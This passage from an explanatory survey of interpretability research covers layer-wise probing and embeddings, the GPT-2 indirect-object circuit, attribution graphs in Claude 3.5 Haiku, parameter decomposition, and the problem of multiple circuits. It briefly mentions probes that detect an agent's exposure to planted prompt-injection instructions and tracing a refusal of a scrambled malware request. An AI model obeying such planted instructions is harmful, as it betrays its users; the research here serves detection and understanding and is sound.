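The result for two-step facts would be expected if "France" and "Paris" had related directions, which Gurnee and colleagues had tested and rejected as an explanation for Claude. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to separate the two steps. The failures with rhymes and arithmetic may come from mistakes in the replication or from a less capable model. Nanda is persuaded that models store intermediate results in a space that the lens partly reveals, but is less sure about the space's detailed properties or whether they are the same in other models.

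*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a negative result for a much smaller and older model. Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether small models have such a space. More tests should follow, because *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* supplies fitted lenses for eight models, and Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* lets people try the method on open models in a browser.

Any such test will miss concepts that have no single token. In Claude, the lens could show "blackmail" only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built another lens for about 12,700 common words by averaging the activations just before each word. This lens showed "blackmail", but it sometimes showed the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does. Even with a complete vocabulary, a list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" wouldn't show how the model connects these concepts. At some positions, the researchers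 couldn't make sense of the top tokens.

Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some Chinese phrases that English-language models split into several. Nanda's group noticed that tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appeared in the lens after puns, lines of poetry and other ambiguous text. When they pushed the activations away from the directions for these tokens, Qwen recognised puns and rhymes less often. Removing the directions had little effect, though, so the model may not need them to interpret such text.

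## Which layers carry the information that a given task needs?

Programs that search, sort or compare texts often use a language model only to turn each text into a vector, called an embedding. A small classifier or a distance measure then uses the embeddings to produce the result. Developers usually took the embedding from the last layer because they assumed that earlier layers capture only superficial properties of a text.

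Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared the layers of several language models on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Ten tasks involve classifying texts, nine judging how similar two sentences are in meaning, and the rest clustering, ranking or spotting duplicates. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT, LLM2Vec and Mamba. LLM2Vec had been retrained to produce embeddings, and Mamba replaces attention with a running state that it updates at each token. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

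Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*, had already reported these averages:

| Model | Last layer | Best layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 410M | 49.8% | 53.3% |
| Mamba 130M | 46.9% | 50.9% |
| LLM2Vec 8B | 64.7% | 66.8% |

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) found that depth had a smaller effect in newer models. They trained linear probes on nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. Moving the probe from the last layer's residual stream to the one at 60% of depth changed average accuracy by −1.1 to +1.3 percentage points.

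Reading from a different place within the layer helped more. At 60% of depth, probes on the MLP's input (the rescaled stream) beat the baseline by 2.0 to 3.5 points in all nine models. The probes used the average of the vectors at all tokens. Rescaling may have helped because it gives these vectors similar lengths, so a few long ones can't dominate the average. Choosing the best layer while reading only from the stream achieved just 39% of the gain that Odonnat and colleagues got by searching over both layers and places within them.

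### Does compression explain the advantage?

Skean and colleagues propose that intermediate layers keep enough information about a text while discarding noise. They support this with several measures, the main one being entropy. For one text, let Z be the table of activations at a layer, with one row per token. The eigenvalues λ of ZZᵀ measure how much of the total lies along each main direction. Dividing each by their sum gives shares p, and the entropy is

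S = −Σ p · log₂ p

Two tokens are enough to see how it behaves:

| Vectors of the two tokens | Eigenvalues | Shares | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit |
| (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) | 1.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 bits |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 bits |
| (10, 0) and (0, 1) | 100, 1 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.08 bits |

A layer can have low entropy without having compressed the text. In the last row, the two vectors are still at right angles, and the entropy is low only because one is much longer than the other. The very long first-token vector in many language models also lowers entropy, so low entropy in the middle layers is weak evidence that they have discarded noise.

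Another measure, curvature, is the average angle by which the path through successive token vectors turns. Invariance measures test whether two misspelled versions of a prompt get similar vectors. In Pythia 410M, all these measures correlated strongly with task scores across layers. However, this result comes from one model with 24 layers, and two quantities that both change smoothly with depth will often correlate anyway.

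Differences between models also count against compression as a general explanation. Entropy dips in the middle of Pythia but stays high in BERT and fairly flat in Mamba. Intermediate layers still outperform the last one in all three. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 did poorly on classification and retrieval at 40–60% of depth, where entropy was lowest or just starting to rise. Scores usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always at the last one. Odonnat and colleagues found the best depth near 50% in the same model families, but they read the MLP's input rather than the layer's output, which may explain some of the disagreement.

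### Combining several layers

A task may need information from more than one depth. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, choose a set of layers with ridge regression, which fits a linear predictor while penalising large weights:

1. Run the network on 20% of the training data and record every layer's activations X. Let Y be a table with a 1 for each input's correct class and 0 elsewhere.
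2. For each layer, find the weights W that minimise ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖². The solution is W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, so no repeated training is necessary.
3. Pick the layer with the best combination of low error and variance spread evenly over directions.
4. Remove from each remaining layer whatever the chosen layers already predict, and fit the rest to the part of Y that is still unexplained.
5. Add the layer with the best score. The score also penalises similarity to the chosen layers and rewards class averages that lie far apart.
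6. Stop at three or four layers, join their activations and train a linear classifier on them.

On photographs of cars, this raised the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, from 50.5% to 60.0%. Batra and colleagues also tried all 220 possible sets of three layers in BERT on two tasks. The set their method chose was within 1.2 percentage points of the best set on one task and within 1.7 on the other.

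The results for ModernBERT, a newer model with 22 layers, suggest that the exact choice often matters less than using several depths. Both tasks sort requests to a digital assistant by subject:

| Layers used | Amazon scenarios | MTOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last only | 62.8% | 78.1% |
| Last four | 63.4% | 79.2% |
| Four chosen by curvature | 61.4% | 76.7% |
| Four chosen by entropy | 74.6% | 91.9% |
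| Four at random | 77.5% | 93.9% |
| Four chosen by ridge regression | 78.5% | 94.5% |

The last four layers give the classifier as many numbers as any other four, so the gain can't come from having more numbers. Four random layers did nearly as well as the method's choice, and better than layers chosen by entropy or curvature. Random choice is less reliable, though, since three random layers reached only 66.8% and 88.6%.

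### What training requires of the last layer

The training objective offers a better explanation. A next-token model is trained to produce the right logits from the last layer's vector. A text's topic affects which words are likely, but once the network has used the topic to work out which words are likely, the last vector need not keep it in a form that a topic classifier can read.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) studied this change in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. When a prompt gives examples of a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small", the model has to infer the task. A task vector is the average activation on prompts for one task minus the average over all tasks.

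They trained small transformers on sequences of six symbols. In one experiment, each task was a biased die, so the current symbol had no effect on the next one. In the other, each task was a Markov chain, where the probabilities for the next symbol depend on both the task and the current symbol. If a layer represents the two separately, its average activation for each combination is a plain sum: an overall average, a task vector and a vector for the symbol. The table gives the share of the variation between these averages that such a sum misses:

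| Layer | Dice | Markov chains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 42.0% |
| 5 (last) | 0.4% | 51.2% |

The last layers combine the task with the current symbol for the chains, where predicting the next symbol requires both. They hardly do this for the dice, where the combination is unnecessary. This suggests that the required output determines how the last layers encode the task.

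Yan and colleagues then examined 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights on word tasks such as translation and antonyms. In all of them except Gemma-3-4B, task vectors accounted for the activations best in the middle layers. The J-space in Claude also occupies a range of layers that includes the middle ones. Researchers don't yet know how large models re-encode the task in their last layers.

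### Exceptions to the middle

If the training objective shapes the last layer, the best layer to use for a new task should depend on how closely the objective resembles that task. Skean and colleagues tested five vision transformers on ImageNet. In four of them, accuracy rose up to the last layer. The fifth, AIM, which is trained to predict the next patch of an image, was most accurate in its middle layers. Skean and colleagues concluded that training a model to predict the next element of a sequence causes the middle-layer advantage.

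Predicting the next patch can't be the only reason that a model's best features are in its intermediate layers. *Perception Encoder* (2025), from Meta, describes a vision model that doesn't predict the next patch and instead learned by matching images and videos with text. Its best features for tasks such as detecting objects and estimating depth were still in intermediate layers. Odonnat and colleagues found that in AIMv2, a successor to AIM, no layer beat the last layer's MLP activations on eight of 18 image datasets.

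Their results across 15 vision models fit the similarity explanation better. The harder a dataset was for the usual last-layer probe, the more it helped to probe a better point in the network (rank correlation 0.87). When they trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on corrupted ones, the best depth for probing moved earlier as the corruption got worse. This resembles the tunnel effect in image classifiers. The best point to probe was often the MLP's hidden activations, but these usually have more dimensions than the residual stream, which gives a probe an advantage.

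It is unclear how more training data affects which layers carry useful information. Batra and colleagues think that training on varied data spreads this information over more layers. For the car photographs, their method chose layers 4 to 6 of 12 in CLIP but the last three in a model trained only on ImageNet. But Odonnat and colleagues found that models trained on more data gained less from reading out information at a better point in the network. The models differ in many other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the data.

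In models trained to produce embeddings, late layers often work best. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) compared layers as a source of token vectors for finding documents. The final layer of jina-embeddings-v4 beat all the others by more than 2.5 points, but the best layer in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was layer 28 of 36. Prompting an ordinary language model can also make a late layer work best. *ReverseEOL* (2026) used methods that prompt such a model to condense a text into its next token, and the second-to-last layer was usually the best or close to it.

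Fine-tuning also makes the last layer more useful. After Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned a vision model on a new dataset, probe accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer. Using fewer layers can still work better. *Superior Molecular Representations from Intermediate Encoder Layers* (2025) cut off molecular models at different depths and fine-tuned the remaining layers. The best shortened model beat the full model in about 71% of combinations of model and task, and the average gain across all combinations was 8.5%.

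Within each family of language models, larger models gained more from reading the MLP's input at 60% of the model's depth, but the best relative depth stayed between 50% and 70%. In vision models, size had no significant effect on the gain.

### Early, middle and late properties

*Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (2026) summarises earlier research on language models as finding surface features in the lower layers, grammar in the middle layers and meaning in the upper layers. Newer results support parts of this order. Rizwan and colleagues could identify the token at a given position most easily in the first layers. It became harder to identify towards the middle layers, then somewhat easier, then harder again, so the layers do not progress steadily from wording to meaning.

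Some tasks need only surface features. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) looked for signs of social bias in GPT-2 and BERT. The last layer was never the best, and in five of eight cases the best was layer 1 or 2, probably because particular words indicated the bias. In wav2vec 2.0, a speech model, Batra and colleagues' method selected layers 0 to 3 for detecting fake recordings and layers 5 to 8 for recognising emotions.

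One input can also require different properties at different depths. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave language models visual puzzles written as grids of numbers. Each puzzle has three examples of a hidden rule, such as "recolour the objects inside the rectangle". The researchers recorded the activations at the end of the third example. They then measured how often the activations for two puzzles with the same property were closer together than those for two puzzles with different properties, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

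In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the representations of puzzles with the same layout were closest together. In later layers, the required action mattered more, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects. The score for actions started at 61.6% in layer 0 and was highest in layer 39, where it reached 73.4%, compared with 62.5% for layout. Puzzles with the same action may also look alike, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only visually similar puzzles. The peak score for actions fell only to 71.6%, while visual features alone gave 60.0%. The middle layers therefore represent something about the action beyond the visual properties that the researchers measured.

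### Choosing a layer

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that researchers commonly use the middle layer or try only a few layers. For language models, Odonnat and colleagues recommend using the MLP's input 60% of the way through the network. This choice beat the last layer in 78% of 216 combinations of model and task. They chose 60% after seeing results on the same benchmark, so the rule still needs testing on other tasks.

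With labelled examples, searching all layers takes little compute, because one pass over the examples records every layer's activations. But choosing the layer by its test score tends to overstate its accuracy. If 32 layers all had a true accuracy of 80% and each were tested on a separate set of 400 examples, the best would score about 84% on average by chance. In practice all layers share one test set, so their errors overlap and the bias is smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured a bias of 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points.

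*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by choosing the layer on training data only:

1. Divide the training examples into five parts, keeping matched pairs together.
2. For each of the 32 layers, fit a simple probe on four parts and score it on the fifth. Repeat until every part has served as the test.
3. Choose the layer with the highest average score, or the earliest one if several tie.
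4. Only then evaluate the probe on new data.

The search for the best layer has to be repeated for each model. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes to detect whether an AI agent had read text containing planted instructions. The best layer was very early in Qwen3.5-9B but early to middle in Qwen3.5-27B. Even within one model, there is often no single best layer. When *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeated its layer selection on 50 splits of the data, layer 30 was chosen 16 times and layer 29 was chosen 13 times.

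A high probe score doesn't show that the network uses the layer the way the probe does. For instance, Odonnat and colleagues' probes receive an average over all tokens, whereas a language model computes its next token from the last position. Mondorf and colleagues say the link between their puzzle representations and the model's answers is only correlational. Qwen3.5-27B's representations grouped puzzles by action, yet the model solved all ten test grids for only 23% of the puzzles.

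Yan and colleagues tested whether their small transformers use the task-vector directions in their middle layers. When they removed these directions, the models lost at least 84% of the benefit they got from context on the main training tasks, but at most 13% on new tasks. Removing a different set of directions had the opposite effect, and removing random ones did little. They haven't yet run this test on the pretrained models.

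## Can one decision be traced from input to output?

Even when researchers know which layers carry the information for a task, they still need to find out how the network's parts turn it into one answer. To do this, they look for a circuit. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are parts such as attention heads, neurons or features. An edge connects two nodes when the output of one feeds into the other. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that is thought to produce a particular behaviour. If researchers have identified the circuit correctly, the network should still produce that behaviour when they remove everything else.

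### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out the best-known circuit in a language model. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was higher in 99.3% of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% for the model on this task, probably because it counts an answer as wrong when any other token scores higher.

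A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found heads that do roughly this (layers count from 0):

1. At the word after the first "John", "previous token heads" record that the word before was "John".
2. At the second "John", "duplicate token heads" attend to the first "John", and "induction heads" attend to the word after it. Both kinds add to the stream that this name is a repeat and where it first occurred.
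3. At the last word, "to", four "S-inhibition heads" in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" and copy this information to the last position. (S stands for the subject, John.)
4. Three "name mover heads" in layers 9 and 10 form their queries from the stream at the last position. The copied information lowers their attention to "John", so most of it goes to "Mary".
5. The name mover heads copy the name they attend to, which raises the logit of "Mary".

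Two more kinds of head bring the total to 26. "Negative name mover heads" lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. Eight "backup name mover heads" take over when researchers remove the regular ones. Removing all three regular name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, an example of self-repair.

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the logits. Ordinary patching changes everything after the patched head, so they used a variant called path patching. They took a head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names, fed it to only one later part of the network, and kept the other heads in between at their normal values. They first identified the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect the queries of those heads, and so on back to the names.

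The researchers also tested some of the proposed roles separately. When they passed names through the weight matrices that a name mover head uses for copying, the same name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

#### Three tests of a circuit

Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model, and F(C) the difference when only the circuit C runs normally. Wang and colleagues replaced each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that contain three different names. They then applied three tests, where C∖K is the circuit without a set of parts K:

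| Test | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | F(M) and F(C) are close |
| Completeness | F(M∖K) and F(C∖K) stay close for every set K of parts in the circuit |
| Minimality | For every part of the circuit, there is some K such that also removing this part changes F(C∖K) noticeably |

Faithfulness alone isn't enough. Suppose a model has two identical chains of heads, A and B, and either one alone gives a logit difference of 4. A circuit with only A is perfectly faithful. But if we remove A from both the model and the circuit, the model still scores 4 and the circuit scores 0, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit with both chains passes this test. It is also minimal, because once B is gone, removing A takes the score from 4 to 0.

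The 26 heads scored 0.46 less than the whole model, which makes the circuit 87% faithful. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the score by little more than 1% of the original difference. The circuit did less well on completeness. Removing random sets of heads, or all heads of one kind, gave similar results in the circuit and the model. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the two scores differed by as much as 3.09.

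A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's score, which made it more faithful than the full circuit. But random removals revealed much more easily that it was incomplete. Faithfulness scores alone are therefore not enough to tell which of two circuits describes the model better.

All the MLPs kept running, so the 87% also isn't the circuit's share of the computation. Without the MLPs after the first layer, the model couldn't do the task at all, and Wang and colleagues didn't work out what these MLPs contribute.

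The circuit did help Wang and colleagues correctly predict a weakness. If the model relies on finding the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. With "Mary had a good day" inserted before the last sentence, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

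### Attribution graphs

Anthropic published a method that traces single answers and breaks the MLPs into features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024.

The method starts by training a stand-in for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. At each layer l it computes features a(l) from the residual stream x(l), and these features can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

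a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l)x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l)a(1) + … + D(l→l)a(l)

Here ŷ(l) is the estimated MLP output, E and D are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at a typical token.

Replacing the real MLP outputs with these estimates gives a "replacement model". In a test on a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement's top token matched the original's on 50% of prompts, counting only prompts where the original's top token was correct but had a probability below 80%. That is too unreliable for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers correct the replacement separately for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add an error term, the difference between the real MLP output and the estimate. They also fix the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their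 values for that prompt.

The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the error terms supply whatever the features miss. Nobody can interpret these terms, which appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs.

With attention and rescaling fixed, a feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Each contribution is an edge in the attribution graph and equals the earlier node's activation times a weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature with activation 4 connects to a "say Austin" feature with a weight of 0.5, and a "say a capital" feature with activation 3 connects to it with a weight of 0.4. If an error term adds 0.3, "say Austin" receives 2 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 3.5, of which 0.3 is unexplained.

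Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They drop the signs, scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, and put them in a table N. The powers of N count longer paths, so the total influence of one node on another along all paths is

N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

Researchers keep the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes can remain, and the researchers group those with related meanings by hand.

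A graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. The researchers therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by inhibiting or activating the same features in the original model.

#### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital, or memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

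In Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features. Together, these activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". Direct edges also connect "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas".

The researchers then inhibited features inside the model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but not the "Texas" features. When the researchers inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model gave words that weren't capitals.

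In the most direct test, the researchers replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the same sentence and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to give that answer. The swap therefore shows that the model can use its representation of the state to find the capital, but not how much of the original answer came from this step and how much from the memorised shortcut.

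These tests are coarser than the graphs. The researchers usually change whole groups of features at once and choose the layer where the effect is largest. To inhibit features, they push them to negative values, which never occur in normal use. In the 18-layer model, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. But predictions of a whole layer's activations were reasonably good just one layer after an intervention and much worse in later layers. The replacement model may reproduce each step better than a long chain of steps.

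#### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They built the method and chose the prompts themselves. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One major cause of failure is that the method takes the attention weights as given. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because the name occurred earlier, but not why the model attended to it. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the list but not to anything about 1945. The analysis of the indirect-object circuit does explain this kind of step, since the circuit's S-inhibition heads change where other heads attend.

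Error terms can also prevent researchers from tracing a decision. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so they couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal. For ordinary text in the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output came from the input words through features, and the rest came from error terms. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a model may give an answer because a feature that would have prevented it has been switched off.

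### Splitting the weights

Goodfire's parameter decomposition takes apart the model's own weights instead of training a stand-in for its MLPs. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each table of weights as a sum of very simple tables:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term measures its input along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. Many such sums are possible. Training looks for one in which the model needs as few terms as possible for any given token and the rest can be partly or completely removed, in any combination, without changing the output. To enforce this, training searches for the combinations of removals that change the output most.

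The decomposition of a language model with four layers and 67 million weights used about 10,000 components, of which an average of 205 mattered for a given token. Unlike attribution graphs, the decomposition also covers the weights that determine attention. Many of the components in those weights span several attention heads.

For the text "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues looked for the components behind this prediction twice, once with the search for damaging combinations and once without it:

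| Components kept | Probability of "her" with the others removed | With the others removed in a damaging combination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six components form two paths. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next position, and the other encodes that a pronoun such as "her" often follows "lost". The same six also work for "The lady lost". But they make "her" far more likely than the full model does, because they leave out the components that favour other words, so they explain only part of the computation.

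For "The prince lost", six components were again enough to produce "his". Those six still produced "his" when given the princess sentence, which suggests that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless something counts against it.

The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says these results cast some doubt on circuits found by other methods, most of which don't search for damaging combinations. However, the larger circuit is harder to understand, and the paper doesn't try to explain all 150 components. The test can also be too strict, because a search can exploit random interference between components that the model never uses together. The number of components a prediction "needs" therefore depends on how hard researchers try to break the circuit, and nobody knows how hard they should try.

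The decomposition is also imperfect. When each component was weighted by its estimated importance for the token, the model predicted text only about as well as it had after 9.4% of its original training.

### Contributions to the output

A neuron can be highly active without affecting the answer, or can count against it. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, therefore measure hidden units by what they contribute to the output y. In the simplest version, the contribution of a unit with activation h is

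contribution = h · ∂y/∂h

In the exclusive-or network, the output is h₁ − 2h₂. The input (1, 1) gives activations of 2 and 1, so the neurons contribute 2 and −2, which cancel to give an output of 0. For deep networks, Melander and colleagues use a version of this calculation that averages the slope over several steps, so that the contributions add up to the output.

The CODEC method calculates these contributions for many images and uses a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels (feature maps) that tend to contribute together. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, fewer channels contributed to each decision in later layers. In early layers, a channel that strongly raised the winning class's logit in some parts of an image usually lowered it in others. In later layers, these raising and lowering effects were less closely linked.

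CODEC could also pick out the channels that matter for one class. Removing the 2% of a layer's channels most important for "black widow" sharply reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Choosing channels from activations alone required removing more of them for the same effect.

This is good evidence that the channels matter, but the method analyses each layer separately, so it doesn't trace a decision from input to output. Melander and colleagues also measured contributions to the winning logit rather than to the difference between two logits, so a channel that raises the logits for "black widow" and another spider equally would still count as a contributor.

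### Models built to be traced

Another option is to train a model whose circuits are small from the start. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight strongest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero.

The model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 as the next word after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". With only a circuit of 11 neurons left running, it kept 95% of this probability. Some of these neurons respond to particular words, one responds to hunger, and others make verbs such as "eat" more likely. When only those 11 were removed, the probability fell to about a fifth of its original value, so the other neurons can still produce part of the answer. In 14 of 15 more prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to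 keep 95% of the probability, and the median circuit had 12.

The sparse model needed MLPs eight times as wide as an ordinary model's to reach the same loss. But descriptions of its neurons correctly predicted whether they would be active 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues think the extra width could be acceptable in large models, since mixture-of-experts designs already add a lot of width without a matching increase in computation. They haven't tested this beyond children's stories. Other researchers have obtained compact circuits by making the weights sparse instead of the activations.

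### More than one circuit

All this work assumes that there is only one circuit behind a behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or perfectly.

They searched in both of the usual directions. Starting from the network, they listed all its circuits and found many that computed exclusive-or perfectly on their own. They also found several ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logical steps. Starting from the algorithm, they took two algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed the interchange test with a perfect score, each in several places in the network.

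The exclusive-or network with two hidden neurons shows how one neuron can be interpreted in two ways. Its first neuron, h₁, counts how many inputs are 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. If we treat both 1 and 2 as "on", h₁ computes "at least one", and the next step has to rule out the case where both inputs are 1. If we treat only 1 as "on", h₁ has already computed the answer. Both interpretations fit all four input combinations. An intervention can decide between them here, because the second neuron, h₂, shouldn't matter under the second interpretation, yet setting it to zero changes the output for (1, 1). But Méloux and colleagues found conflicting algorithms that passed even tests based on interventions.

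One reply, which they discuss, is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If two circuits both predict what a model will do and let engineers change its behavior, engineers can use either. This holds as long as both circuits lead to the same predictions in the cases that matter. If one implies that a model refuses a request because the request is harmful, and the other implies that it refuses because the request contains a certain word, their predictions about new requests will differ, and someone has to find out which is right.

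Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers who want a single explanation use stricter criteria or combine several kinds of evidence. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would probably rule out some of the rival circuits, because if a network has two working copies of a mechanism, the explanation would have to include both. Goodfire's search for damaging combinations is stricter still. Neither test has been shown to leave only one circuit, and neither determines how to interpret a circuit's parts.

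It is unclear how serious the problem is in large models. They have far more possible circuits than a network with six hidden neurons, but they also handle far more inputs, which gives researchers more chances to tell two explanations apart.

### How much of a large model has been explained?

Researchers have no accepted way to measure what share of a model's behaviour they can explain. Hilton's estimate of less than 0.01% for a top model is an informed guess. The one-quarter figure for attribution graphs is a share of prompts, and each graph explains only one output token, so a 500-token answer would need 500 graphs.

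Researchers have probably studied addition more systematically than any other behaviour in a commercial model. Ameisen and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, some features estimate the rough size of the result, while others respond to the last digits 6 and 9 and promote numbers that end in 5. Together they favour 95, and almost no feature represents the complete answer before the last layers. Even in this simple case, the researchers mislabelled several features when they looked only at examples of text. For instance, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to the digits 6 and 9.

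Explanations of single answers don't easily combine into a general one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active in all of them. Circuits may not carry over between models either. Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that directly affect the choice of name in GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, but not all of these heads attended to the names.

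The most complete accounts therefore cover very small networks. For large models, researchers have partial accounts of selected answers. In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues still describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warn that this gap could widen as models grow.
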